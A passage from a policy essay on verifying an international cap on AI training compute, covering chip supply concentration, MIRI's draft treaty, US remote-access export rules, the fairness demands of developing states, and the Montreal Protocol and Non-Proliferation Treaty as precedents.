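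That count stays complete only if nobody sets up a production line elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten would therefore halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot track, and refuse chipmaking equipment to anyone outside the regime. Halting untracked production needs the cooperation of China, whose own chips are few by world standards but would otherwise go uncounted. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States would have to cooperate in refusing equipment.

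Taiwan also poses a diplomatic problem, because it has the strongest hold on chip production but probably could not join an agreement in the ordinary way. China regards Taiwan as a province and would almost certainly refuse to sign a treaty that named it as a state. The problem can be managed, since the International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected Taiwan's nuclear facilities for decades even though Taiwan is not a member.

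### Who can legally cut off supply

No dataset measures legal power over the supply of chips. Each producing state can restrict exports from its own territory, so Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan all have some of this power. The United States has the most, because its rules also affect companies and data centres abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. The same rule closed a loophole for chip factories. TSMC and Samsung then began to pause some shipments to Chinese firms, including ByteDance and Baidu, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by ChinaTalk. The US rule changed what these companies delivered without the Taiwanese or South Korean government signing anything.

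A state that can block chip exports does not thereby have the right to inspect chips already delivered. The United States can block chip sales to a data centre in Johor, but it cannot send inspectors there without Malaysia's permission.

### How many states that makes

The table gives the four measures, with production divided into its steps and an extra row for the nationality of developers.

| Measure | Leading states and their shares | States needed for about 90% |
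|---|---|---|
| Location of chips (supplied from 2022 to June 2026) | United States 72%, China about 10% | At least three; the data do not allow an exact count |
| Ownership of chips (end of 2025) | American companies at least 71% of compute; Chinese companies 5–6% of chips by number | Two, if they own two-fifths of the unassigned chips; otherwise more |
| Training compute by developer's country (August 2026) | United States and China, nearly all | Probably two |
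| Production: design | United States; Nvidia alone over 60% | Probably one |
| Production: fabrication and advanced packaging | Taiwan, almost all through TSMC | Probably one |
| Production: high-bandwidth memory | South Korea (two firms) and United States (one firm); shares not available | At most two |
| Production: extreme ultraviolet lithography | Netherlands, 100% | One |
| Legal power to cut off supply | United States has the widest reach; Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan control their own exports | No percentage applies; one state may be enough to stop a shipment |

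This evidence largely supports the premise that compute lies in a few core states, but "few" means more than two. The United States and China have most of the clusters that train frontier models today. An agreement that also controls production needs Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, for a total of six governments. It also has to deal with the countries that host large data centres, which already include Malaysia and Indonesia and will include the Gulf states if the campuses planned there go ahead.

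These governments could accept different inspections. Inspectors in the Netherlands would need to know where ASML sends its machines, and inspectors in South Korea would need to count memory chips, but neither group would have to see what any chip had computed. The most intrusive checks would apply to data centres, and so to the United States, China and the other countries that host them. This makes a tiered agreement easier to imagine than the number of countries involved might suggest.

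Covering 90% of chips is not enough if a single training run outside the agreement can defeat the cap. The remaining tenth of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count would be about two million, enough for twenty clusters of 100,000. Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei in northern China had about 66,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, less than a twentieth of what Colossus 2 has now. Even at half its rated speed, it could reach MIRI's draft cap of 10²⁴ operations in under nine hours.

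### An American data centre on foreign soil

Oracle's data centre on Batam shows that it can be unclear which compute an agreement should count as a given state's. The site is American-owned but located in Indonesia, and ChinaTalk lists it among those whose tenants are probably Chinese. If the United States and China agreed to inspect each other's large clusters, it is unclear whose permission inspectors would need to visit this one.

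Foreign inspectors would need Indonesia's consent to enter a data center there, whoever owns the building, because international law bars officials from exercising their powers on another country's territory without its consent. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in 1987, when they agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles and inspect each other's bases. Some of the American missiles were in Europe, so the United States signed a separate agreement with Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany to let Soviet inspectors in.

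With Indonesia's permission, the inspectors could enter the building and perhaps count the racks. To open the racks and attach monitoring equipment, they would need Oracle's cooperation, which the American government could order or forbid. To learn what the chips had computed, they might need records or code from the tenant. If the tenant were Chinese, Beijing could forbid it to hand anything over, though Beijing would have no authority over the building. Deep verification of this site could thus depend on three governments, and an agreement between only the United States and China would leave out Indonesia, which controls access to the building.

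Indonesia would have a much lighter obligation than the core states. It would admit inspectors to a foreign company's building, which would hold few of Indonesia's own secrets. A government might well agree to that while refusing to open its own laboratories.

Technology could reduce the need for the host country's consent. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the response time limits how far the chip can be from each server. An American company could also send records of its chips' activity to its headquarters, where inspectors could examine them. But someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, and the company could leave some chips out of its records.

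Nobody doubted whose missiles were at the missile bases, but in a commercial data centre one company may own the building, a second the chips and a third the model in training. One of the large Johor sites belongs to Bridge Data Centres, which is backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital. Megaspeed, which has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and is under criminal investigation in the United States, was at one point due to rent space in Malaysia from Bridge. It is hard to say whether a cluster under such an arrangement would count as American, and Epoch assigns ownership without strict legal criteria.

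A treaty would need a stricter rule. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a model. It requires members without nuclear weapons to accept checks on nuclear material in their territory, under their jurisdiction or under their control anywhere. A similar clause for compute would often make two or three states responsible for the same cluster. That overlap would be untidy but safer than a rule based on ownership or location alone, under which no member would be responsible for some clusters.

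Even so, the clause would cover only compute with some tie to a member. The United States could forbid its companies to build in countries that refuse inspectors, and China could impose the same rule on Alibaba, which according to iG runs six data centres in Malaysia. Neither rule would directly bind DayOne, the Singapore-based company that operates the two largest sites in Johor. The core states would need Malaysia's cooperation to inspect those sites.

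## Controlling outside states through the chip supply

The United States and China could not inspect a data centre in Malaysia without that country's consent, but they might not need to if they could keep large numbers of chips from reaching it. The concentration argument assumes that they can do this everywhere, and so keep all outside states below the dangerous scale without deep verification. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, they estimate that the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years, so a longer halt would require some control over AI development in other countries.

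Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, is the most complete design for such a hold. An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, each of which could veto any decision. A technical body would keep the records and coordinate the inspectors.

### From the factory to a declared cluster

Each member would first have 120 days to find every existing cluster above 16 H100-equivalents on its territory, place it in a declared facility and send the technical body a register of the chips, listing their serial numbers and how they are connected. Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it was once it had the necessary security and monitoring, while someone with a few hundred chips might have to move them into a bigger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Any later move would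 require two weeks' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors had certified its destruction.

The limit of 16 follows from the draft's rules on training, which require monitoring of runs that reach 10²² operations and ban those that reach 10²⁴. Using 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles their speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the first threshold and two years to reach the second. An owner could not get round the limit by splitting a larger cluster between two buildings, because the draft counts machines as one cluster if they are linked at more than 25 gigabits a second or work together on the same task.

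As in Koopmanschap and Barten's proposal, monitors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared cluster, and any factory they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because so few firms are involved. AI chips also have far more memory than the phone processors made in some of the same plants, and special circuits for multiplying matrices, so the two are easy to tell apart. The Council could also limit yearly production so that no member built up the capacity to race ahead suddenly.

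In their earlier report, Scher and Thiergart also preferred tracking chips to watching for data centres, and figures in the newer draft suggest why. The draft estimates that intelligence agencies can easily find a site with 100,000 chips and can probably find one with 10,000, but it is uncertain about 1,000. A search could therefore miss a data centre large enough to break the training cap within a month. Chips are easier to track because nearly all advanced ones come from a few factories.

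A ledger of chips also shows when some are missing. If factories have made a million chips and inspectors can account for only 950,000, they know 50,000 are somewhere else. An agency that has found forty data centres has no comparable way to tell how many it has missed.

The ledger also needs an accurate starting count, but manufacturers have already sold millions of chips that nobody tracked. Some other plans leave these out on the grounds that new chips will soon outnumber them. Scher and colleagues disagree, and argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. An error of one per cent in Epoch AI's count of the world's chips would leave about 200,000 unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues would reconstruct the starting count from several years of sales records, and check it against power consumption, intelligence and reports from whistleblowers.

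Each member's own police and regulators do much of this work, and a state that has not joined has no counterpart to them. For such a state, the ledger would show at best how many chips had arrived, not where they had gone since.

### Refusing chips to non-members

Under the draft, members could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval, while non-members would face a presumption of refusal. Selling the machines that make chips, even between two members, would need the agreement of the whole Council, because a factory can make chips for much longer than the few years a chip stays useful. Scher and colleagues particularly want to prevent a country from joining, building its own supply chain and then leaving.

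The draft restricts more than AI chips. Members would need the technical body's permission to sell non-members other advanced chips, including any made at 28 nanometres or finer. Manufacturers reached 28 nanometres around 2011, so the restriction would cover ordinary processors for phones and laptops. Few economies could do without those for long. The threat of losing access would give governments a strong reason to join, but every chip company in the member states could lose a large market and would therefore have a reason to lobby for exemptions.

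Non-members could still rent AI chips located in member states, where monitors would check that nobody used them for prohibited training. Controlling outside states without inspecting them works best here, because they get to use the chips and no inspector has to cross their borders. The draft mentions that members could cut off this access too, although that would remove one of the gentler ways of keeping outside states content without chips of their own.

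None of these measures removes the chips that non-members already own. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects this stock to shrink as chips break down and become obsolete. Obsolescence matters commercially but does little to prevent a dangerous training run, because the run takes the same number of operations however fast the newest chips are. The draft would also ban research into better chips, so old ones would take longer to become obsolete.

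That leaves physical failure, which is slow. Suppose an outside state has 100,000 H100s and a fifth of the remaining chips fail each year. After ten years it would still have almost 11,000, which could reach the draft's cap in a little over two days at half their rated speed. The stock would take 21 years to fall below 1,000. The state could make it last longer by keeping some chips in storage.

The Technical Governance Team therefore considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of AI chips join. Refusing to sell chips can replace inspection in a country that has hardly any, but a country that already has large clusters, as Malaysia does, must either join and accept inspectors or remain a danger for many years.

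If refusal fails, the draft authorises "Protective Actions" against any state credibly trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it has joined. These begin with sanctions and visa bans and can extend to sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Members would promise not to retaliate against one another for such actions, but non-members would not be bound by that promise.

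A government considering a strike would also need good evidence of what the chips were doing, not just where they were. Intercepted messages or a defector might provide it. Without it, the members would risk either bombing a harmless data centre or leaving a dangerous one alone. Inspectors would provide that evidence, so their absence is more dangerous when the members threaten force.

### What a state without chips can still do

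Even a perfect embargo would leave non-members several ways to weaken the agreement, and the Technical Governance Team lists them frankly.

Outside states could attract researchers. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000 and report a common belief that only a few hundred of them are critical to frontier development, so a small number of departures could matter. The agreement would put some of these people out of work, and Scher and colleagues want members to fund jobs for them in safer research. Members would also make it illegal for their citizens to assist banned research anywhere, but a member can arrest an offender abroad only if the host government cooperates or the offender travels.

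A non-member could host work that a member wanted to hide. Even the suspicion could damage the agreement, since the United States and China would each wonder what the other was doing in third countries. A non-member could also keep improving algorithms and hardware, which would reduce the cluster size a dangerous project needs. The Technical Governance Team thinks a state with little compute would take many years to cancel the members' advantage this way.

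Monitoring non-members also costs money, and each member pays the most at the start, when there are many states to monitor and few to share the work. This may make small countries hesitate to join. Companies would also press their governments to stay out, because joining would leave them competing with foreign firms that do not pay for compliance.

Chip controls do little about these problems, since none of them requires many chips. MIRI therefore still aims for a broad membership, at least as large as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's. Even a membership that large would fall short of the draft's own standard, since Scher and colleagues hold that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. India, Pakistan and Israel obtained nuclear weapons without joining the treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it.

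In MIRI's plan, the chip supply is largely a means of recruitment. A state that joins can buy chips, use the members' computing clusters for beneficial work and get help with the costs of monitoring, but it has to admit inspectors if it buys more than 16 H100-equivalents. A state that stays out loses access to chips and may find its AI services banned from members' markets. Most governments would have to choose between having few chips and admitting inspectors, which is a sensible way to match the depth of verification to the risk. If the plan succeeded, the agreement would be broad, with deep verification wherever there were chips. The members would have overcome the tradeoff between depth and breadth by penalizing refusal, rather than by finding that the agreement could work without most states.

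### The controls that exist now

No government has a system like this. The closest is a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the US Commerce Department. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers foreign data centres with Chinese customers and took effect on 19 November.

The rule responds to a gap in earlier controls. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but it appeared they could rent them abroad. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and many of the new data centres there served customers in China. The new licence requirement for data centres applies when a large customer or its parent company is headquartered in China or another country under an American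 arms embargo. The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American companies that file reports.

In some respects this resembles MIRI's design. American control over a chip now continues after the chip is sold. If a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer years later, it needs a new licence, and data centres already serving such customers had 90 days to obtain one. The bureau has also warned governments that tolerate evasion to expect import restrictions or tighter limits on their own chip purchases. In effect, it is trying to control what happens inside foreign data centres by threatening their chip supply, without sending inspectors.

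Private companies do the checking. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the bureau expects chip sellers to obtain records of how a data centre vets its customers, including for Chinese ownership. A seller has to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. These records can show who rents the chips, but little about what the chips compute. The rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems, although a company could later use the same chips for training.

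The threshold of roughly 760 H100-equivalents is also about 47 times as high as the draft treaty's. A Chinese company that rented just under that amount could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month, with the chips running at half their rated speed. It could then rent the same amount at another data centre, because the rule adds sites together only if they share computing resources or workloads.

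These differences follow from the rule's purpose. The bureau is worried about Chinese weapons and espionage, so the rule restricts customers by nationality. MIRI's draft restricts training runs by size, because MIRI fears superintelligence from any source. A British company could rent a hundred thousand chips without triggering the control on Chinese customers, and an American company can build as large a cluster at home as it can afford. To support a halt, the rule would need to cover American companies as well.

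Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had previously advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill that would have given it authority over such rentals. The bureau now maintains that its rules have barred them to Chinese companies since 2023. A court or the next administration might disagree. The new rule formally repeals a January 2025 rule that, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), had imposed a worldwide licensing requirement for advanced chips. The earlier rule was closer to what MIRI's draft would need, but the government never enforced it and announced its withdrawal within four months. A halt that may have to last decades needs controls that several governments are bound to maintain.

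The closest thing to a group of such governments is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025. In mid-November 2026, ten of its participants signed the San Francisco Declaration (VOA, 2026): the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They pledged to work together against theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks the industry depends on.

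Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed the declaration, although their firms perform the two steps in chip production that are hardest to replace. Of the six governments whose cooperation matters most for controlling production, only the United States, Japan and South Korea signed. Malaysia and Indonesia, which host large data centres for Chinese tenants, did not sign either. The American government can still pressure firms in all these places through its export rules, but the declaration does not commit their governments to anything.

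Signing does not bring reliable access to chips either. Under the new American rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore and, according to Holland & Knight, to the United Arab Emirates, though there are exceptions in both cases. Israeli chip designers cannot obtain the "authorized" status that would make it easier to have their designs manufactured. MIRI's plan depends on members being treated better than outsiders, but access has just become harder for three of the ten signatories.

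### China as target and partner

Current US policy treats China as the main country to keep chips from, whereas Scher and colleagues give it one of the two seats on their Executive Council. This conflict is the central difficulty in basing an agreement on existing controls.

No version of the plan works without China. China has too many chips for an embargo to hold it below the dangerous scale, and it has nuclear weapons, so strikes on its data centres would risk a far worse war than strikes on a small state's. It also makes its own AI chips, which it could sell to countries the United States had cut off. The Technical Governance Team says that outside countries would find it virtually impossible to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware if the members included China, the United States and their close allies. The core states must therefore agree with each other before they can control outsiders.

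If China joined, the United States would have to reverse its policy and let China buy AI chips with a presumption of approval, as long as they went into monitored clusters. This would probably reduce smuggling, because a country that can buy chips legally has less need to smuggle them. But China would still need American consent to import chipmaking machines, and the draft's ban on research into better chips and manufacturing methods would stop it from catching up on its own. The draft acknowledges that the United States would lose its lead in AI under the agreement. The United States and its allies would keep their lead in making chips, however, which Beijing might find just as hard to accept.

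The controls give China a reason to build a chip supply chain that no foreign government can cut off. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in an interview that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 processors, the most advanced it may buy under licence, because it was trying to develop its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that China was probably many years behind. Bessent has an interest in presenting American policy as firm and effective, and Chinese companies may have had other reasons not to order. But if he is right, China is already giving up foreign chips it could buy in order to become less dependent on them.

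American controls may not be the main cause of China's effort to build its own chip industry. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first broad American restrictions on AI chips, and it would probably want its own industry whatever the United States did. But the controls have made the effort more urgent, and have made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips that they might otherwise have thought too slow.

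Defenders of the controls can reply that withholding chips gives the United States more to offer in a negotiation. It could lift its restrictions in exchange for inspections, much as MIRI's team would use access to chips to recruit other countries. China's companies clearly want more advanced computing than they have at home, since they rent so much of it abroad. If they could already buy as many chips as they liked, an offer of chips would be worth little to Beijing.

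This argument is reasonable, but it works only if China believes that the restrictions would end if it agreed to inspections. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If the controls are meant to preserve that lead, no concession on inspection would remove the reason for them. The bureau reviews licence applications for the restricted data centres case by case, which leaves room for a bargain, but Bessent was describing how the limits would tighten. The two governments agreed that week that a human should be involved in any major military operation, so chip controls do not rule out every agreement on AI. That agreement appears to involve no inspections, and VOA reported that an emergency channel for serious AI incidents, which the two sides had discussed in September, was not yet operating.

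The offer also loses value as Chinese chips improve. An American government therefore has a reason to trade away its controls early if it expects to trade them at all, and to tighten them if it expects to keep them. China cannot easily tell which the government expects to do.

Even a sincere exchange would be lopsided, because the United States could not take back chips it had delivered, while China could expel the inspectors at any time. Selling the chips in yearly instalments would help. If a fifth of China's imported chips failed each year, stopping deliveries would halve its stock in about three years, but that would be a slow penalty if China had decided to race. Scher and colleagues mention faster penalties, including hardware locks that stop a chip from working unless several members keep renewing its licence, and switches that the United States and China could each use to permanently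 shut down the other's clusters. China would then be buying chips that a foreign government could turn off, which would give it another reason to prefer its own chips unless those had to carry the same locks.

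## What outside states can refuse, and what they would want

The United States and China could not control the chip supply alone, even if they agreed on everything. They would also need Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, which are core states but would be outside a deal between the two. Countries that host large data centres, such as Malaysia and Indonesia, could also undermine the agreement, as could perhaps a dozen richer countries that can afford a big training project. Each of these governments can therefore ask for something in return for cooperating.

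### Who can say no

A government that controls a chokepoint can stop supplying the members, or it can keep supplying countries that the members want to cut off. If the Dutch government kept licensing exports of ASML's lithography machines to a country under embargo, that country would have the hardest part of an advanced chip factory. Washington could probably prevent this, because the machines depend on a light source made in California. It has less leverage over tasks that need a government's active help, such as letting inspectors follow silicon wafers through TSMC's plants for decades. Cutting off TSMC to punish Taiwan would also hurt Nvidia, because TSMC makes its chips.

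Taiwan may have the most to lose. Many people there see the world's need for its chips as a reason for other countries to defend the island. Under MIRI's draft, a council on which China has a veto could limit chip production. Taiwan's government would want a great deal in exchange for accepting this, probably including a security guarantee.

The producers already lean towards Washington. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Netherlands joined the American-led Pax Silica initiative in June 2026, and that Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement. But the initiative's founding declaration is not binding, and governments that joined it may not want to help run an agreement in which China has a veto.

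A host state can bar inspectors, as Indonesia could at Batam, or seize a data centre's contents. The owner could then withhold spare parts and software updates, but a banned run on a large cluster might finish in days, before this had much effect. The core states have much more leverage before the chips arrive, because they can make delivery conditional on a right to inspect. It is too late to do this for the chips already in Johor and Batam, but the core states could still impose the condition on new deliveries to those sites.

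A country with enough money and talent can try to build frontier AI itself. A memo on mid-sized economies (Uppsala University, 2026) describes the pressure to do so. Countries that adopt foreign frontier systems come to depend on the states that control them, while those that limit adoption risk falling behind economically and militarily. The memo suggests that mid-sized economies pool their resources and build frontier models together. Such a project could exceed a training cap like MIRI's with about a thousand H100s, long before it matched the American companies. An embargo would come too late to stop Britain, France, Japan and South Korea from doing this, because they already have that many chips.

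### A deal among the few

Most of the United Nations' 193 members control no chokepoint in the AI compute supply chain, host no large cluster and could not easily pay for one. They have little power to stop an agreement among the core states, and they object to it as unfair.

If advanced AI endangers everyone, everyone has a stake in how tightly governments restrain it and, if it is also very useful, in who may use it. A deal among a handful of governments would decide both matters for the rest of the world, probably in favour of the countries already ahead. If the members banned training above 10²⁴ operations but let developers keep the models they had already trained, American and Chinese companies would own the best models anyone could lawfully have, and a developer in Brazil or Nigeria could not legally train an equal. The members would also choose who could buy chips. Under MIRI's draft,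 they could bomb a data centre in a country that had never accepted the rule.

Outside states would also have to rely on the core states' judgment of the danger that justified the agreement. A speaker at a United Nations session argued that the countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks researchers measure and whose safety tests count. The speaker cited a finding that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, take no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance.

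Governments argued much of this at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports that Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the debate, counted 128 delegations that spoke about AI, up from five in 2022. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users" of technologies designed elsewhere, or just recipients of rules they had hardly helped to shape.

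*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from eleven governments, which show that outside states want different things. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted every state to have a chance to shape the rules. Bangladesh's prime minister asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. India's foreign minister said each nation has a right to develop its own models, a right that is much harder to reconcile with a cap. Nigeria's vice president refused to surrender his country's technological future "to paranoia", and Argentina's president opposed regulating AI in advance.

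Others were more open to restraint. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Türkiye's president called for a UN convention. Finland and Norway launched an appeal for independent testing of frontier models before release, and for governments to explore an international institution. The Norwegian government said 22 leaders supported the appeal at its launch.

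The countries that complain about fairness are mostly not the ones with the power to refuse. Barbados could not block a deal, while Japan, which could, used its speech to promote principles and a code of conduct that it had already developed with other governments. Negotiators who cared only about making the agreement work could satisfy the producers and hosts and ignore nearly everyone else. That might succeed for a few years, but over decades some of the ignored countries would acquire chips or host data centres, and they would have little reason to respect rules made without them.

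China has taken up the complaint on their behalf. VOA reported that after the San Francisco Declaration was signed in November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI. The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 called for urgent action on the uneven distribution of resources and the "unfair distribution of power". Tanner and colleagues note that 29 countries signed an agreement at the conference to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials plan to base in Shanghai.

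This position suits Beijing while the exclusive groupings are American. A two-member council with a Chinese veto would be more exclusive than Pax Silica, and China would have to defend it to the 29 signatories. Chinese officials negotiate with Washington about AI, so they see no general conflict between talking privately and publicly supporting inclusiveness. But a formal agreement to deny chips to other countries would be much harder to explain than a channel for reporting accidents.

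The objection is strongest against the embargo and the threat of force, which the core states would impose on governments that never consented. It is weaker against the United States and China limiting their own training or inspecting each other, because they need nobody's permission to do so and other countries would be safer for it. Having no agreement would be no fairer to those countries, because they would then bear the risks of a race in which they also had no say.

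Giving outside states a say could also improve the agreement. In the earlier example, two core states bargaining alone agreed to much less inspection than was best for all eleven states. Countries that fear frontier AI and have none of their own to hide have strong reason to demand strict inspections.

### What the Global Dialogue produced

In July 2026 the United Nations gave outside states a forum of their own. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva for two days, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a working-level delegation. The General Assembly had created the Dialogue by consensus, and it had no power to bind anyone.

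Its main product was a summary by the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists the four areas of emerging convergence they reported: AI is promising for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks; gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern it; human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout a system's life; and no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of this commits a government to limit training or admit an inspector.

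The consultations beforehand were more informative about what governments would accept in a bargain. Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the statements delivered in Geneva, judging that universal access to AI was the only recurring theme that could yield commitments. Governments disagreed about human rights and said little about where states might deal with AI as a threat to peace.

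The meeting also produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" to link the many existing initiatives on AI governance. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) predicts that it will help other countries agree on shared terms and ways to report incidents, but will not impose binding limits on the United States or China. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said universal agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" to find, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026).

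The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, its last session under its current mandate. It is useful for finding out what outside states want, but nothing it has done so far suggests it could negotiate deep verification.

### Heavy duties for a few, light ones for the rest

The main reply to the fairness objection is a tiered agreement. States with large clusters would accept deep verification, and states that make chips would let inspectors count them. States that host foreign-owned clusters would admit inspectors to those sites. All other states would file a short annual declaration, which in most cases would report no large clusters. In return, they would get access to computing, safe applications and technical help. Gilligan's result on unequal duties supports this design, since light terms for most members need not weaken the terms for the rest.

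The tiers would be easier to defend if they depended on clusters rather than on lists of countries. A country would take on heavier duties when it built a large data centre and lose them when it closed its last one, so no country would be permanently in a lower class. To check a country's declaration that it has no large clusters, however, inspectors would need the ledger of chips and a right to visit at short notice if the figures were inconsistent. Even the lightest tier therefore requires some consent to inspection, although most countries might never receive a visit.

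*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would both monitor safeguards and share the benefits of AI, so it would have something to offer the countries it inspected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) similarly promotes nuclear energy while inspecting it. Under a companion agreement, countries could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI.

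Most governments in the Geneva consultations asked for what such an agency could provide, but the sums under discussion are small. UN secretary-general António Guterres proposed a $3 billion fund for skills, data and affordable computing in February 2026, according to The Tribune's *AI future can’t be dictated by a few countries or billionaires* (2026). At 2025 prices, the whole fund could buy about 96,000 H100s, with roughly a fifteenth of the computing power of Colossus 2. In July Baerbock said it was too early to discuss figures and that the UN would not set up the fund before September.

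The offer also has to be reliable. Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic's latest models offline to comply with export controls. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called the move "strictly nationalist". The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says that dependence on American frontier AI has given Brussels a new incentive to seek technological sovereignty. A government that has seen this will put less trust in any promise of access that Washington can cancel. Chips on its own soil would be more dependable, but they would require more inspection, and the government could keep them if it later left the agreement.

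Even dependable access would not satisfy every country. The Geneva co-chairs wanted "capacity, not access alone". Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026) reported that leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, committed in September to cooperate towards a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem". A cap of 10²⁴ operations would still let countries train many models for local languages or public services, but not a national competitor to the best American model. No amount of technical help would make up for that in a country that wanted one. Such a country would be more likely to accept the cap if American and Chinese companies also had to stop training models above it.

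A tiered agreement of this kind limits deep inspection to a few states, but more than a few have to sign it. Earlier treaties have used several parts of this design.

### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray gases that damage the ozone layer. It could take effect only after at least eleven members with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no country had to act alone. When it took effect in 1989, its members were 29 states and the European Community, which accounted for about 82% of world consumption.

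Members of the Montreal Protocol reported their own production and trade, and no international inspectors entered their factories. From 1990 members stopped importing CFCs from nonmembers, and they later stopped exporting to them. Nonmembers that could show they were following the rules were exempt from these restrictions. Developing countries that used little CFC had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members agreed on a fund to pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member has since joined.

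The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for recruiting outside states. It started with the countries that mattered most and combined penalties for staying out with money for joining. It also gave poorer countries real control over that money, since seven developed and seven developing countries sit on the committee that runs the fund. An AI agreement could copy all of this. It could also adapt the protocol's threshold for entry into force, taking effect only once its members hold a set share of the world's compute.

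The Montreal Protocol is much less helpful on verification, because CFCs escape into the air, where scientists can measure them, and training runs leave no such trace. When emissions of one banned CFC rose again in the 2010s, monitoring stations detected the increase and helped to trace much of it to eastern China. The treaty could also start with 18% of consumption outside its rules, because protecting the ozone layer is a total-effort problem. A training cap does not have that margin. Chemical companies also developed substitutes for CFCs, so countries could stop using them without giving up refrigeration. Existing models could replace a banned frontier model for many purposes, but not for a government that wanted a military advantage.

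### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons. All other parties must renounce them and accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material. The five nuclear states don't have to accept inspections, although they have volunteered some civilian sites. An AI agreement would reverse this by sending most inspectors to the states with the most powerful technology.

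The reversal would remove much of the treaty's unfairness, but also a source of its strength. The nuclear powers designed a system that inspected other countries, while the strongest AI powers would have to inspect themselves and each other. The IAEA also has good reason to concentrate on countries without weapons, because it needs to catch new programmes. Iraq was a party to the treaty and had inspectors at its declared sites, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found it had been running a secret weapons programme. The IAEA then sought wider rights of access. An AI agreement that relied on outside states' declarations alone would be open to the same deception.

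The treaty text was only part of what kept countries from building weapons. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models the choice of a state with a regional rival. If it alone builds nuclear weapons, it gains influence worth *z* at a cost of *c*. The nuclear powers offer it a payment *a* to join the treaty and disarm, and threaten a sanction *d* if it refuses. If its rival has disarmed, it receives *a* by joining and *z* − *c* − *d* by staying out. It therefore joins, provided that it means to comply, when

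*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*.

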